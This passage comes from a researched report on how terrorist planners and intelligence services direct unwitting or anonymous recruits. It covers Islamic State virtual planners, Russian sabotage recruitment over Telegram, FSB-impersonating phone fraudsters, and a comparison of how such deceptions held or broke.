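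Shortly before an air strike killed him in April 2016, al-Amriki passed Yazdani on to another planner, whom the cell knew only by a screen name. Indian officials thought this man was Indian because he spoke fluent Hindi, but they had not confirmed his identity. Yazdani carried on, and because he had never met al-Amriki either, the change of handler made little practical difference to him.

The new planner acted as a cutout, so the cell never dealt with the arms seller directly. He told the men where to collect two pistols and, when these turned out to be rusty, where to leave about $1,000 to pay for weapons. After their arrest, the men could not tell the police who had left the weapons, or even confirm the planners' nationalities.

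The cell had no comparable protection. Its members knew one another and talked on phones that the police were tapping. They could not follow a video on making explosives that the planner had sent them. The police heard them discussing how to "cook the rice", took it for a crude code, and arrested them on 29 June. One investigator said officials learned the full extent of the plot only because the men confessed and gave up their passwords.

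The men's families deny there was a plot and accuse the authorities of planting evidence. Confessions made in custody deserve some caution, but the reporters themselves found a signed pledge of allegiance that Yazdani had said the cell put online. It was on a file-sharing site, uploaded at about the time he had given, and the investigators had not known it was still there. The pledge supports his account of the cell's loyalty but cannot confirm the story about the weapons. Telugu360 reports that Indian investigators charged eight people.

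A planner can stay anonymous for years after the police have caught his recruits. Telangana Today (2026) describes another Indian case, which began in January 2020. By the summer of 2026 investigators had charged 20 people, one of whom had pleaded guilty, but they were still trying to trace the online handler.

Identifying a planner may not help much either. Indian intelligence believed that one planner, Yusuf al-Hindi, was in touch with more than 800 Indians. The Hindu's *Three IS operatives from Hyderabad among 15 convicted by NIA Special Court* gives his real name as Shafi Armar and reports that a Delhi court sentenced 15 people in October 2020 for a conspiracy he had directed. Armar directed it from Syria, where the Indian police could not arrest him.

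### Attackers in Germany and France

On 18 July 2016, a 17-year-old asylum seeker attacked passengers with an axe on a train near Würzburg, in southern Germany. Six days later, a Syrian man blew himself up outside a music festival in nearby Ansbach. Both exchanged messages with handlers until minutes before their attacks. They wounded about 20 people in total, and only the attackers died.

The messages reported by Anchorage Daily News show that a planner could encourage an attacker from a distance but could not train him properly or make a determined one wait. The teenager's handler urged him to use a car because it would do more damage, but the teenager replied that he had no driving permit and wanted to enter paradise that night. The man in Ansbach set off his bomb too early.

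The planner Rachid Kassim brought together strangers in France. The two men who murdered an elderly priest in Normandy in July 2016 met only days beforehand, after Kassim, their handler, introduced them. That September, French police arrested a group of women over a failed car bomb near Notre-Dame in Paris. One of them, Sarah Hervouët, had been preparing a separate attack in the south, in which Kassim expected the police to kill her. When she no longer wanted to carry it out, he put her in touch with women already planning the Paris attack. According to Gartenstein-Ross and Blackman, none of the women had known one another before.

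At first each recruit could identify only a screen name, but Kassim gave up some of that protection whenever he introduced two recruits to each other. He could also lose a recruit by asking too much, because people who know what a task is for can refuse it. In Minnesota, Abdul Raheem Ali-Skelton turned down two planners who asked him to carry out an attack. A court later convicted him of lying about the contact.

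### The brother in Sydney

*Operation Silves* (Zammit, 2020) reconstructs the Sydney plot from Australian court records. In January 2017 Tarek Khayat, a Lebanese member of Islamic State in Raqqa, contacted his brothers Khaled and Mahmoud, who lived in Sydney and supported the group. Through him they came to work for a planner the court called the Controller. The Danish broadcaster DR identified him as Basil Hassan, an engineer from Denmark, but the brothers apparently did not know his real name. Tarek already knew his brothers were committed, whereas most planners had to judge strangers from their messages.

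Recruits often failed to build their own bombs, so the planners had a partly built one mailed from Turkey. Khaled gave them a cousin's address, and there is no sign that the cousin knew what was in the parcel.

A third brother, Amer, also lived in Sydney. Khaled and Mahmoud had little to do with him because he drank, gambled and was gay. In June they learned that he was planning to fly to Lebanon. They offered to drive him to the airport and gave him extra luggage, supposedly containing presents for the family. One bag contained the bomb, hidden in a kitchen appliance. They intended it to explode in mid-air and kill some 400 passengers, including Amer.

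Amer was neither serving a cause nor being paid. He knew the people who gave him the bags and was wrong only about their contents, like the imaginary clerk who thinks his sealed packet contains brochures. Carrying presents home for relatives is so ordinary that he had little reason to ask questions.

On 15 July a check-in agent told Amer that his hand luggage was too heavy and that he would have to pay or repack. He went back to the car. A courier who knew the plan might have paid the fee or left something else behind, but Amer had no reason to care which bag he took. Khaled worried that the agent's attention had made discovery more likely, so he removed the bomb, and Amer flew without it.

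Khaled then lied to Hassan, claiming that Amer had decided to hand the luggage back and that Khaled had found out only at five o'clock. The judge thought Khaled had removed the bomb and lied about it to protect himself. Hassan depended on Khaled's messages and photographs and had no apparent way to check his account. GARBO had blamed failures on invented sub-agents in much the same way.

The brothers then planned a poison gas attack, but Khaled mixed the chemicals incorrectly. On 26 July a foreign intelligence service, Israel's by several accounts, warned the Australians, who had not known about the plot. Police arrested the brothers three days later. A court sentenced Khaled to 40 years in prison and Mahmoud to 36. The bomb probably would not have reached the plane anyway. Police tested a replica at several airports, and security detected it every time.

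Amer had not known about the plot, but Lebanon charged him with terrorism, for which he could have been executed. He wrote a statement saying that he had known, but his interrogators had allegedly tortured him. Australian authorities had always considered him a dupe, and the Lebanese court acquitted him in September 2019. Many news reports still repeat the Lebanese prosecution's claim that a bomb was hidden in a Barbie doll, but Zammit finds no support for it in the Australian records. The story may have begun with Mahmoud, who had hinted at a bomb in a doll to mislead the police.

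### How common the plots were and how often they killed

Three counts give some idea of how many plots involved a virtual planner.

| Place and period | Plots and attacks | With online contact or direction | What the researchers counted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States, March 2014 to March 2017 | 38 | 8 | Any digital communication with a planner |
| Europe, 2014 to October 2016 | 38 | 19 | Online instruction from Islamic State's networks |
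| Australia, September 2014 to April 2020 | Up to 24 | 5 | Plots that Zammit classes as virtually planned |

Hughes and Meleagrou-Hitchens (2017) give the American figures in *The Threat to the United States from the Islamic State’s Virtual Entrepreneurs*. They call the planners "entrepreneurs" because the planners more often offered encouragement and contacts than detailed orders. They also found six other terrorism cases involving planners, some about travel to join the group, for a total of 14 cases and 19 people in the United States.

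Hughes and Meleagrou-Hitchens take the European figure from *Jihadi Terrorism in Europe* (Nesser, Stenersen and Oftedal, 2016). The European share is more than twice the American one, but the two are hard to compare. The American researchers used a looser test, counting any communication, and their sample included plots that Islamic State had only inspired, while the European sample covered plots linked to the group. Nesser and his colleagues agreed that more terrorists were receiving instructions online, but thought it too early to speak of a new paradigm in recruitment.

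Cragin and Weil (2018) found in *“Virtual Planners” in the Arsenal of Islamic State External Operations* that virtually planned attacks in Europe and the United States had been less successful than those by returning foreign fighters. This is unsurprising, since many of those fighters had training and combat experience. But Zammit reports that, in Cragin and Weil's data, virtually planned plots were also less likely to kill anyone than plots by people who started on their own.

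Contact with a planner left evidence that the police could find, and planners sometimes asked for bombs that their recruits could not make. Bahrun Naim, an Indonesian planner in Raqqa, was in touch with young men who attempted at least six attacks in just over a year, and nearly all the plots attributed to him failed. Deadly exceptions included a January 2016 shooting in Jakarta that killed four people.

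The comparison may also be somewhat unfair to the planners, because investigators can miss the messages behind a successful attack. Officials first described several remotely guided attackers as "lone wolves". On the day of the 2015 shooting in Garland, Texas, one of the gunmen exchanged 109 encrypted messages with a terrorist overseas, and the FBI could not read them. If nobody discovers such contact, the attack is counted as self-started.

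Some of the American plots might have come to nothing without the FBI. Lutchman's three accomplices were all working for the bureau, and they gave him $40 for a machete and other supplies because he had no money.

### How investigators found the plots

Like his recruits, al-Amriki could not see who was writing to him. In 2016 he put Mohamed Jalloh, a former National Guard soldier in Virginia, in touch with another of his American contacts, who was an FBI informant, hoping that the two would plan an attack together. In 2018 a planner in Syria reportedly sent two bombs to a supposed sympathizer in Lebanon who was actually an intelligence agent. SOE had made the same mistake when it dropped weapons to the German reception parties.

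Police also learned much from phones and computers. Sid Ahmed Ghlam, a student who intended to attack a church near Paris in 2015, shot himself in the leg, and police found messages on his laptop from two handlers telling him where to collect his weapons. Investigators later identified the handlers as French citizens who had gone to Syria and were using criminal contacts in France to supply him. In North Carolina, Justin Sullivan's father called the police because his son was destroying Buddha statues. An undercover FBI agent then talked to Sullivan online, and Sullivan's phone contained messages from Junaid Hussain, a British hacker who had become one of Islamic State's best-known planners.

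Gartenstein-Ross and Blackman probably overstate the case when they claim that without end-to-end encryption the authorities would have disrupted these plots essentially every time. Zammit notes that early planners often used ordinary channels, and that Amedy Coulibaly, who killed five people in Paris in January 2015, received guidance by email. Encryption also failed to protect the Hyderabad cell, because its members discussed the explosives on tapped phones.

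Western governments also killed the planners. An American air strike killed Hussain in August 2015, and in February 2017 a coalition strike in Iraq targeted Kassim and reportedly killed him. Of the eight American plots, seven led to charges in 2015 and only one in 2016. The deaths may help explain the drop, but cases also take time to reach court. In the Hyderabad case, al-Amriki's successor had taken over before the bomb fell. Islamic State's loss of Raqqa in October 2017 probably did more damage, but contacts continued, and Zammit cites a count of 18 European plots between autumn 2017 and summer 2019 in which the plotters had some contact with the group.

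### Islamic State Khorasan and the attacks since 2024

Islamic State can still cause mass killings without a planner. In December 2025, gunmen attacked a Hanukkah celebration at Bondi Beach in Sydney, killing 15 people and wounding 40. According to *The Bondi Attack*, all earlier jihadi attacks in Australia since mid-2014 had killed fewer people combined. In its newsletter, Islamic State claimed to have inspired the attackers, not to have directed them.

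But Islamic State's branches have kept the method. *Islamic State-Khorasan Province's Virtual Planning* (Dass, 2024) describes how the Afghanistan-based branch guides violence through online messaging platforms. In India, prosecutors have charged three men with planning a mass poisoning under the guidance of foreign handlers linked to Islamic State, according to Deccan Chronicle's *NIA Charges Three in ISIS Bioterror Plot*. No court has yet tested those allegations.

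On 22 March 2024 gunmen killed more than 140 people at Crocus City Hall, a concert venue outside Moscow. American officials blamed Islamic State's Khorasan branch. In an interrogation video shown by Russian state media, one suspect said a stranger had contacted him on Telegram and promised him half a million roubles, then about $5,400. The suspects appeared in court with obvious injuries, so the statement is poor evidence. Islamic State also published the attackers' own footage, which suggests at least one of them knew whom they were serving. But if the suspect was telling the truth, the planner relied partly on money, as state services do when they recruit strangers online.

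## Recruits hired online for sabotage in the Russia–Ukraine war, 2022–2026

Since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Russia has hired people across Europe to watch military sites, vandalize monuments and set fires. Many are low-level agents, untrained people who work for small sums and may never meet an intelligence officer. Islamic State's attackers had mostly sought out the group, but many of these recruits answered an advertisement or did a job for an acquaintance. Most knew they were breaking the law, but not always who they were working for. In Russia, callers posing as officials have talked people into burning army recruitment offices, and Moscow blames Ukraine.

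### Why Russia turned to amateurs

After the invasion, European governments expelled hundreds of Russian intelligence officers working under diplomatic cover. Those officers could have met and trained potential agents in person. According to *Russian Intelligence Recruits Refugees and Migrants in NATO Countries for Espionage* (Mikhailov, 2025), the expulsions, sanctions and better counter-intelligence made the old methods nearly impossible. The FSB and the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, turned to refugees, migrants and other people in difficulty.

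Western officials gave the Financial Times much the same explanation, which The Moscow Times' *Russia Uses Ex-Wagner Operatives to Recruit 'Disposable' Saboteurs in Europe* (2026) summarizes. They said that people who had once recruited fighters in poor Russian regions for the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary company, were now looking for Europeans who needed money. Their governments would like the expulsions to have worked, but the timing fits the officials' account.

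Russian services had managed agents from a distance before. Riehle (2026), in *Dismissing Russian Agents as ‘Disposable’ Misses How Espionage Works*, points out that when Soviet officers could not safely meet an agent, they told him to buy a particular model of radio and sent him instructions over it. Their successors use Telegram, a messaging app that also carries many job advertisements.

### How an order reaches the recruit

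An order usually passes from an intelligence officer through a handler and one or more cutouts to the person who does the job. OCCRP's *'Make a Molotov Cocktail'* (2024) quotes a German security source as saying that low-level agents "often don't even know who they are working for". They may not be able to tell whether it is an intelligence service or organized crime, and the long chain of middlemen makes it hard for investigators to tell too.

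Reporters have observed the lowest level of the recruitment chain by posing as recruits. LRT's *Filming drones, burning jeeps in Lithuania. Behind Russia’s sabotage network* (2026) is a shortened English version of an investigation by the Russian-language outlet Vot Tak. It counts more than 20 million Telegram posts in the first months of 2026 offering easy, well-paid work that turned out to be sabotage. The recruiters left the posting to other accounts. Many lasted only a few days, and more than 80 per cent of the accounts used phone numbers from India, Iran or Arab countries.

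Each post named a recruiter to contact. One recruiter, who called himself Jan Pol and later Sasha, told a reporter that he earned $15,000 a month for answering 100 to 150 messages a day. He consulted a "senior boss" before offering the larger jobs. A recruit who burned a car for Sasha could give the police only an account name and whatever record the payment had left, and Sasha may not have known much about his boss either.

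Sasha also used a false flag. He sent recruits to a Telegram channel that claimed to belong to citizens fighting the Ukrainian authorities and to have "absolutely no connection to Russia". A Ukrainian who hated conscription could have seen the work as a protest. But on 15 May 2026, Sasha offered $500 for proof that drones were being launched at Russia from Lithuania. Four days later, Russia's foreign intelligence service accused Ukraine of planning such launches from the Baltic states. This suggests someone above Sasha knew what Moscow wanted, although it could be a coincidence.

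Other recruiters openly name the principal. In August 2025 a Telegram video signed by Russian military intelligence (the GRU) invited Russians abroad to write in and become heroes. It led to an account called "GRU". When a reporter posing as a resident of Riga asked what he would be paid for photographing Ukrainian fuel trucks, whoever replied swore at him and said that love of his homeland should be enough. RFE/RL's *The Russian Neo-Nazi Behind A Shadowy GRU Recruitment Campaign* traced the video to Melodiya, a unit affiliated with the GRU, and named its deputy head. A patriotic volunteer might work harder if he knows he is serving the GRU, but he can also tell the police whom he is working for.

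### Schuurman's 145 agents

*Russia’s low-level agents*, a study by Bart Schuurman of Leiden University, covers 145 people who worked for Russia in Europe between 2022 and 2025. Schuurman compared their backgrounds, roles and deployments statistically, then mapped who was connected to whom (social network analysis) to work out how the networks were organized.

The typical agent was a man in his mid-thirties, so the common picture of reckless teenagers is misleading, at least for this group. Ukrainians, Russians, Moldovans and Bulgarians were heavily overrepresented. *Mapping Russia's covert low-level agent networks in Europe* (Schuurman, 2026), the university's summary of the study, adds that more than a third of the agents took part in several operations and more than a quarter worked in several countries.

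The networks were hierarchical and compartmentalized, apparently so that Moscow could deny any connection with the people who set the fires. But officers sometimes bypassed the cutouts and dealt with agents directly, and their poor security exposed some of these links. Schuurman concludes that this makes it harder for Moscow to claim ignorance.

The dataset includes only people who have been identified, which may distort the figures. An agent who does three jobs has three chances of being caught, so reused agents may be more common in the dataset than among all recruits. On the other hand, investigators may not have discovered everything an agent did before his arrest.

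### The parcels from Cologne

A trial in Stuttgart shows how little each person in a chain may need to know. On 18 August 2026, the city's higher regional court gave its verdict on three Ukrainians who had sent two parcels of car parts, each with a GPS tracker inside, from Germany to Ukraine. *German court convicts Ukrainian man in alleged Russian sabotage plot* (Fornusek, 2026) names the men as Yevhen B., Daniil B. and Vladyslav T.

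A report by the news agency dpa in Rhein-Zeitung describes the chain, which nobody at the trial disputed. In March 2025 a middleman in Mariupol, a Ukrainian city under Russian occupation, asked Yevhen B. to send the parcels through a Ukrainian delivery company. Yevhen B., who was 30, lived in the Swiss canton of Thurgau. He passed the job to Daniil B., a 22-year-old acquaintance across the border in Konstanz, who ordered the car parts and packed them with the trackers. The delivery company turned out to have no branch in Konstanz, so Vladyslav T., a 25-year-old acquaintance in Cologne, posted the parcels from there.

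The court was convinced that a Russian state agency had ordered the shipment to look for opportunities for sabotage, but could not say which one. The trackers would show the parcels' route. European officials already suspected Russia of sending incendiary parcels from Lithuania in 2024 that went off in Germany, Poland and Britain, but Moscow denies it.

Prosecutors believed the three men were preparing something similar. The Generalbundesanwalt, Germany's federal prosecutor, alleged in *Indictment Filed for Conspiracy to Commit Arson and Espionage for Sabotage Purposes* (2026) that Yevhen B. had promised his Russian contacts he would take charge of sending parcels that would catch fire on the way. The judges did not accept this, as they found no reliable sign of such a plan in the men's messages, even in coded language. Atlas News' *German court convicts Ukrainian man over parcel bomb plot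 tied to Russia* (2026) quotes the court's spokesman as saying the court could not establish a concrete sabotage plan on the Russian side either.

The remaining question was what each man had known about the two parcels. The judges convicted Yevhen B. because he had understood that the trackers mattered more than the car parts. He had behaved secretively and tried not to leave traces of his own. He could also have recognized that the middleman was passing on an order from a Russian state body. The judges thought he had acted for the money the middleman promised him, not out of sympathy for Russia.

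Daniil B. and Vladyslav T. received no pay and knew little about the people behind the job. Vladyslav T.'s lawyer said his client had only been doing a favour. The prosecution had to show that the two men had at least thought it possible that they were working for Russia. The judges found that it had not shown this and acquitted both.

Nobody needed to lie to Daniil B. or Vladyslav T. about what was in the parcels. Posting car parts is legal, and people often put trackers in goods they do not want to lose. The suspicious facts were the order from Mariupol, the promised payment and the real importance of the trackers, and there is no proof that Yevhen B. told them any of this. The two men seem to have been in much the same position as the imaginary port clerk with his one column of figures, except that they may not have known there was a secret. Their acquittal for lack of proof does not establish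 that they suspected nothing.

Yevhen B. was sentenced to one year and three months, almost exactly the time since his arrest on 13 May 2025, so he did not have to go back to prison. ČT24's *Ukrajinec dostal v Německu za špionáž pro Rusko 15 měsíců vězení* reports that the court took into account his clean record, his partial confession and that any sabotage was still a long way off. Prosecutors had sought sentences for the three men ranging from two years and nine months to four years and three months. Muller's *German court convicts Ukrainian man over Russia parcel plot* (2026) reports that both the prosecutors and Yevhen B. could appeal.

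The acquittal may not repair the damage to the other two. Vladyslav T.'s lawyer, Martin Heising, told Reuters that the charges would probably ruin his client's future in Ukraine for life (Blasshofer and Reichert).

### The supposed Interpol officer

Some members of a Bulgarian spy ring in Britain said they had been wrong about whom they were working for. Their tasks came from Russian intelligence through Jan Marsalek, an Austrian businessman wanted for fraud after the collapse of the payments company Wirecard. According to the Crown Prosecution Service's *How prosecutors brought a Russian spy ring operating in the UK*, Marsalek instructed Orlin Roussev, who passed tasks to five other Bulgarians. They followed people across Europe, including on flights, and sometimes used false identities.

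These five knew each other, unlike recruits hired through a job advertisement. Biser Dzhambazov, who worked for a medical courier company, was in a relationship with two of the others, Katrin Ivanova and Vanya Gaberova. According to Euronews (2025), Gaberova had left another member, Tihomir Ivanchev, for Dzhambazov. Dzhambazov also claimed to be an Interpol officer, and members who said they had believed him could argue that they thought they were helping to investigate criminals.

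The Interpol story suited the work, since police officers also follow suspects and take hidden photographs. A simple check would have shown that Interpol helps national police forces cooperate and does not send out its own undercover teams. But checking would have meant doubting a boyfriend or a friend, as Ethel Gee would have had to doubt Harry Houghton when he introduced her to an American commander.

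Ivanova, Gaberova and Ivanchev stood trial, and both women said Dzhambazov had deceived and manipulated them. In March 2025 the jury convicted all three of spying for an enemy state. Mr Justice Hilliard, who had heard three months of evidence, sentenced the whole ring on 12 May (Hilliard 2025, *R v Roussev and others*). He accepted that Ivanova would never have become involved without Dzhambazov, but told her she had thrown in her lot with him "by free choice", according to BNT's *Six Bulgarians in the UK sentenced to between 5 and 10 years*.

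CFJC Today's *6 Bulgarians convicted in UK of spying for Russia get prison terms* reports sentences of nine years and eight months for Ivanova, eight years for Ivanchev, and six years and eight months for Gaberova. The Stuttgart judges had two parcels and some messages as evidence, while the London jury had evidence of repeated surveillance in several countries, during which the defendants had much more time to wonder what they were doing.

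### Callers who claimed to be the FSB

In Russia, phone fraudsters who used to steal people's savings have also persuaded them to attack public buildings. *The police are already looking for you. I'm a scammer* (2025), an investigation by the independent Russian outlet Mediazona, describes victims setting fire to army recruitment offices, banks and police cars, and others pouring green dye into ballot boxes.

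Callers usually start by trying to get money from the target. In August 2023, two people claiming to be FSB officers telephoned Alexei Belozersky, a 50-year-old from Yekaterinburg. The New Times reports that they persuaded him over three days to take out bank loans totalling 5.4 million roubles. He then threw three petrol bombs at the regional recruitment office, and he says the callers ordered him to do it. A court sentenced him to 14 years.

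After taking a victim's money, the callers use several methods to persuade him to commit arson. Some promise that he will get his money back, while others make him afraid of the authorities. According to UNITED24 Media's *Russian soldier sentenced to 15 years for arson of military equipment*, callers took 350,000 roubles from a conscript in the Murmansk region, told him that he had just financed the Ukrainian army, and said that he could avoid the consequences by burning military vehicles.

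Other callers present the arson as police work. Kyiv Post describes one who said the fire would distract the staff of a recruitment office while the FSB investigated them for fraud. Callers posing as bank employees told a woman in Mozhaysk to drive out criminals who were supposedly hiding in the local recruitment office. Both accounts come from Ukrainian outlets, which have an interest in making Russians look foolish and their courts cruel, but Russian journalists describe similar cases.

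These victims probably knew more about the act than the women who attacked Kim Jong-nam did, because they could see that they were starting a fire. The callers deceived them about who wanted the fire and made a crime sound like an official duty. By then the victims were also frightened or in debt, and presumably less able to notice how implausible it was that the FSB would ask pensioners to burn down government offices.

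Russian courts have mostly punished the victims as terrorists. By January 2025 Mediazona had counted at least 187 arson attacks organized by such callers since the invasion, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *St. Petersburg pensioner jailed for 10 years for military recruitment office* (2025). Mediazona counted 34 in ten days of December 2024, according to Meduza's *Police blame Ukrainian scammers for wave of arson attacks and explosions* (2024). The court gave the St. Petersburg pensioner ten years even though investigators had opened a separate fraud inquiry and forensic experts had called her a "biodrone" whom someone had used in the interests of an enemy state.

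Deception is a weaker defence for someone who throws a petrol bomb than for someone who sends car parts by post. But terrorism normally involves a political purpose, and a woman who thinks she is helping the FSB catch criminals does not have one. The Stuttgart judges focused mainly on what each man knew. The Russian courts accepted that these attacks were premeditated and gave little weight to the attackers' reasons.

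Who makes the calls is much less certain. The FSB says the callers work from Ukraine. In The Moscow Times' *Russia Pins Recruitment Office Arson Attacks on Ukraine* (2023), Russian prosecutors claim that all the attacks on recruitment offices they had recorded were carried out on instructions from Ukraine, and attribute the increase to the "successful advance" of the Russian army. These claims come from one side in a war, and the trials of arsonists do little to test them. The callers could be working for Ukrainian intelligence, or for criminals with their own motives. Some Russians also burned recruitment offices because they opposed the war.

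At least one such plot may have come from the FSB itself. *Fraudsters from the FSB*, by the Russian human rights organization Memorial, examines the case of Valeria Zotova, whom a man called Andrei asked to start a fire in the Yaroslavl region. Memorial argues that the security services fabricated the case and that a woman who encouraged her was working for them. Shortly before the planned attack, Zotova decided not to burn anything and instead to send Andrei photographs of herself holding petrol bombs outside the target building. The police arrested her in a car there in February 2023, and the court ignored the messages that showed she had changed her mind.

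### What Ukraine has counted

The Security Service of Ukraine (SBU) says it has documented more than 1,400 crimes committed on Russia's behalf since 2023, including about 800 in 2025. The SBU is part of a government at war and decides which crimes to attribute to Russia, and nobody outside Ukraine can check the total.

Court verdicts are better evidence, though these also come from Ukraine. Vot Tak looked at the convictions under two articles of the criminal code between 1 January and 1 June 2026.

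| Offence | Convictions | Recruited through Telegram, according to the court |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sabotage | 25 | 19 |
| Terrorist act | 22 | 14 |

Telegram played a part in 33 of 47 cases, or 70 per cent. In one of these cases, two men from Cherkasy had been looking for easy money in job chats. They burned a railway relay station and two soldiers' vehicles, sent videos to their handlers as proof, and got 15 years each. The courts could establish what these men did and how they were recruited, but often could not name the person who gave the orders. The Cherkasy verdict refers only to unidentified people using several accounts.

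In early 2025, bombs carried by recruits exploded, killing a 21-year-old man outside a recruitment office in Rivne and a 17-year-old boy in Ivano-Frankivsk, whose 15-year-old companion was badly injured. The SBU said that Russian handlers had deliberately killed their own recruits. If so, the handlers had deceived them about the most important part of the job, whether or not the recruits knew they were carrying bombs. But a home-made bomb can explode by accident, and the SBU had a reason to publicize its account, since it would frighten off other young people.

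### Cheap failures and promising agents

Indrek Kannik, who directs an Estonian security research centre, told OCCRP that recruiting saboteurs on social media was "trash fishing". He said that few of the people who respond are useful, but trying costs very little. The recruiters whom Vot Tak contacted promised to pay only after they had seen a video of the fire, so they lost only time if a recruit took fright or got caught beforehand.

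The recruits have had uneven results. In Estonia, they damaged monuments and the interior minister's car, and courts had convicted nine people by September 2024. In Britain, Dylan Earl, a 21-year-old petty criminal, made contact with Wagner through its Telegram channels, and he and four young men he had recruited burned a London warehouse linked to Ukraine. His handlers reportedly cut his £9,000 fee because he had not waited for their final confirmation. The Financial Times reported that the authorities had stopped more plots than the recruits had carried out.

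Riehle, who studies Russian intelligence, thinks calling such people "disposable" is a mistake. He says Soviet services never recruited agents intending to discard them. They gave a new agent a simple task, and if he did it well, they gave him training and a harder one. The Soviets also recruited Japanese prisoners of war and sent them home. One of them, Masaji Shii, later got a job as a linguist with American army counter-intelligence and did serious damage there. Another, Mitsuhashi Masao, turned out to be an American double agent. Riehle worries that by concentrating on the amateurs who get caught, Western services will overlook those working their way up.

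Schuurman's figures give him some support. An earlier version of the study, *Russia's disposable agents* (Schuurman, 2025), covered 127 people. The 2026 version dropped "disposable" from the title. ICCT, a research centre in The Hague, describes an attacker in Poland who reportedly had a longer relationship with Russian intelligence and had already taken part in a failed bombing of a factory in Ukraine.

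Even the crudest recruiters test candidates to some extent. OCCRP and its partners posed as a fictional 26-year-old Estonian called Valeri Ivanov and wrote to a Telegram account called Privet Bot. The account asked for his identity papers and military experience, then told him to practise with a petrol bomb in a forest and send a video. Despite the account's name, a person seems to have written most of its messages.

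But Riehle relies mainly on Soviet practice, and losing an agent probably mattered more to the Soviets. He argues that wasting agents makes no sense when recruits are scarce, but with 20 million advertisements in circulation, the services may not think they are. Most of the people in Schuurman's dataset also had only one known operation.

Reusing an agent also makes it harder to keep him ignorant. Someone who photographs one railway line for a stranger may believe almost any explanation. After photographing four in different countries, he can compare the jobs and make a good guess at who is paying.

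## How ignorance held and how it broke across the cases

The deceptions since 1940 that broke down usually did so because someone who knew the secret revealed it, or because investigators found a message, a phone or a courier that led them to it. Few ended because a recruit guessed who was paying him.

| Case | Who was ignorant | Of what | For how long | What ended it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
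| The Englandspiel | SOE's Dutch Section; Dutch resisters | That the Germans controlled the radios | About two years | Escaped prisoners' reports, then a German farewell message |
| Double Cross | German intelligence | That Britain controlled its agents | About five years | Nothing before Germany's defeat |
| Soviet networks | Some sources and their friends | That Moscow got the material, or who else was spying | 14 months in Berlin after the invasion; five years for Fuchs and Greenglass | Deciphered messages, a defector and a shared courier |
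| False-flag recruits | Agents such as Hofer and Pitts | Which country or cause they served | Months to about six years | Defectors' tips, or the recruiters themselves |
| Crypto AG | Most employees and customers | Who owned the company, and that it sold weakened machines | Up to 50 years | Journalists' reports on secret papers in 2020 |
| Kim Jong-nam | Aisyah and Huong, probably | The employer, the purpose and the act | Six weeks or more | The killing and their arrests |
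| Islamic State planners | Attackers; Amer Khayat | Who was writing to them; what was in his bag | Hours to months | Tapped phones, informants and arrests |
| Sabotage recruits | Low-level agents; victims of phone fraud | Who gave the orders, and sometimes why | Often a single job | Arrest, though some may never learn |

The deceptions that lasted longer were not necessarily better, since the North Koreans needed only a few weeks and the CIA wanted decades. But the durations suggest that training gives limited protection, because SOE and the Abwehr had codes, files and experienced officers and were still deceived for years.

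### How the secrets came out

People who knew a secret and chose to tell it did much of the damage. Elizabeth Bentley went to the FBI. Michał Goleniewski gave the CIA the lead that ended the Portland spy ring, and another defector's tip led to Heidrun Hofer. Philip Sherburne did not mean to end anything when he told Michael Wood about the CIA, which he did partly to stop Wood from resigning. None of these people had to work out the secret, and compartmentalization could only limit how much they could reveal.

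When operations shared a courier or a funding channel, discovering one operation usually exposed others. Harry Gold was the courier for both Klaus Fuchs and David Greenglass. Investigators found Fuchs without Gold's help, but Gold then led the FBI to Greenglass. Similarly, the funds through which the CIA paid the National Student Association led from one discovery to others.

Messages and records could expose people long afterwards, as the radio message with Ilse Stöbe's address and the cable about Fuchs's paper did. The minutes of a 1975 meeting embarrassed Crypto AG in 1995. Police now find similar evidence on phones and laptops, such as the handlers' instructions on Sid Ahmed Ghlam's computer.

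Curious experts noticed faults but had trouble getting anyone to act. Leo Marks's suspicions about the Dutch messages led to no action, and managers at Crypto AG overruled the engineers who found weak ciphers. Expert curiosity alone did not end any of the eight cases.

A killing or a fire brings in the police at once, and they start with whoever did it. When that person is a low-level agent, the police often get no further. In a few cases the principal itself ended the deception. The KGB played Hans Adolf Baumgarten its recordings once it had enough to blackmail him, and the FBI arrested Jonathan Toebbe once it had enough evidence to charge him.

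Unwitting people started very few of these exposures, which suggests that ignorance did not fail mainly because they stumbled on the truth. Wood and the Crypto AG salesman Hans Bühler came closest. Both noticed that something was wrong, but their questions mattered because witting people answered them. Wood learned about the CIA from Sherburne, and Bühler got help from Peter Frutiger, who already knew about the rigged machines.

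More often, unwitting people helped an investigation that had already begun. The Malaysian police got the name of a fifth North Korean suspect from Siti Aisyah's phone, but they had already traced the other four through airport cameras.

### What ignorance costs the principal

An unwitting person has no reason to keep the secret once somebody asks about it. Doan Thi Huong kept her contaminated clothes and went back to the airport to look for the man who had hired her. Bühler told his interrogators everything about his Iranian contacts. By contrast, many of Bentley's sources in Washington knew what they had done, and they denied it or said little.

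False-flag recruits can be as discreet as witting ones, because they know the work is secret. K, the consulate technician in the KGB's North African survey, never exposed his recruiter.

People who know the secret can also talk, as Gold and Greenglass did when they confessed. An unwitting person may have little to tell beyond a nickname and a description. Disclosure harms the principal most while there is still something to protect. By the time the police questioned Huong, the four men from the airport had left Malaysia.

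Ignorance also makes it hard for people to adapt in ways that serve the operation. Amer Khayat took his overweight luggage back to the car because he did not know that one bag mattered more than the others. Crypto AG's engineers were skilled, but they kept repairing weaknesses that the owners wanted because they did not know the owners' goal.

The parcels from Cologne show that this does not always happen. Daniil B. could not post them in Konstanz, so he found an acquaintance who could post them elsewhere. He could do this without knowing about the Russian order, because both the favour and the hidden purpose required the parcels to reach Ukraine. Ignorance causes trouble when the cover story and the real purpose call for different decisions, as they did for Amer, who wanted to get home while his brothers wanted one particular bag on the plane.

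Principals found ways to steer unwitting people, but these created new risks. The owners of Crypto AG brought in Kjell-Ove Widman, a mathematician who knew about the operation, to guide the engineers who didn't. This gave one more person the power to expose or defy the owners. The North Koreans rehearsed the attack on Kim Jong-nam until the women carrying it out had almost nothing to decide, but this required meeting them repeatedly.

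### Research on the shape of secret networks

Sociologists and mathematicians have studied who should be in contact with whom in a secret organization. They mostly assume that the members know they belong to one, so their work is more useful for understanding shared links than deception.

In an early quantitative study published in 1993, Wayne Baker and Robert Faulkner examined three price-fixing conspiracies among American makers of heavy electrical equipment in the 1950s, covering switchgear, transformers and turbines. According to OpenScienceASAP's *Review of “The Social Organization of Conspiracy”*, legal businesses with complicated products such as turbines usually work best when they decentralize decisions. The turbine conspiracy, however, had the most centralized network of the three. People at the center of a conspiracy were the most likely to be found guilty, and taking part in one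 of the decentralized conspiracies also raised the risk.

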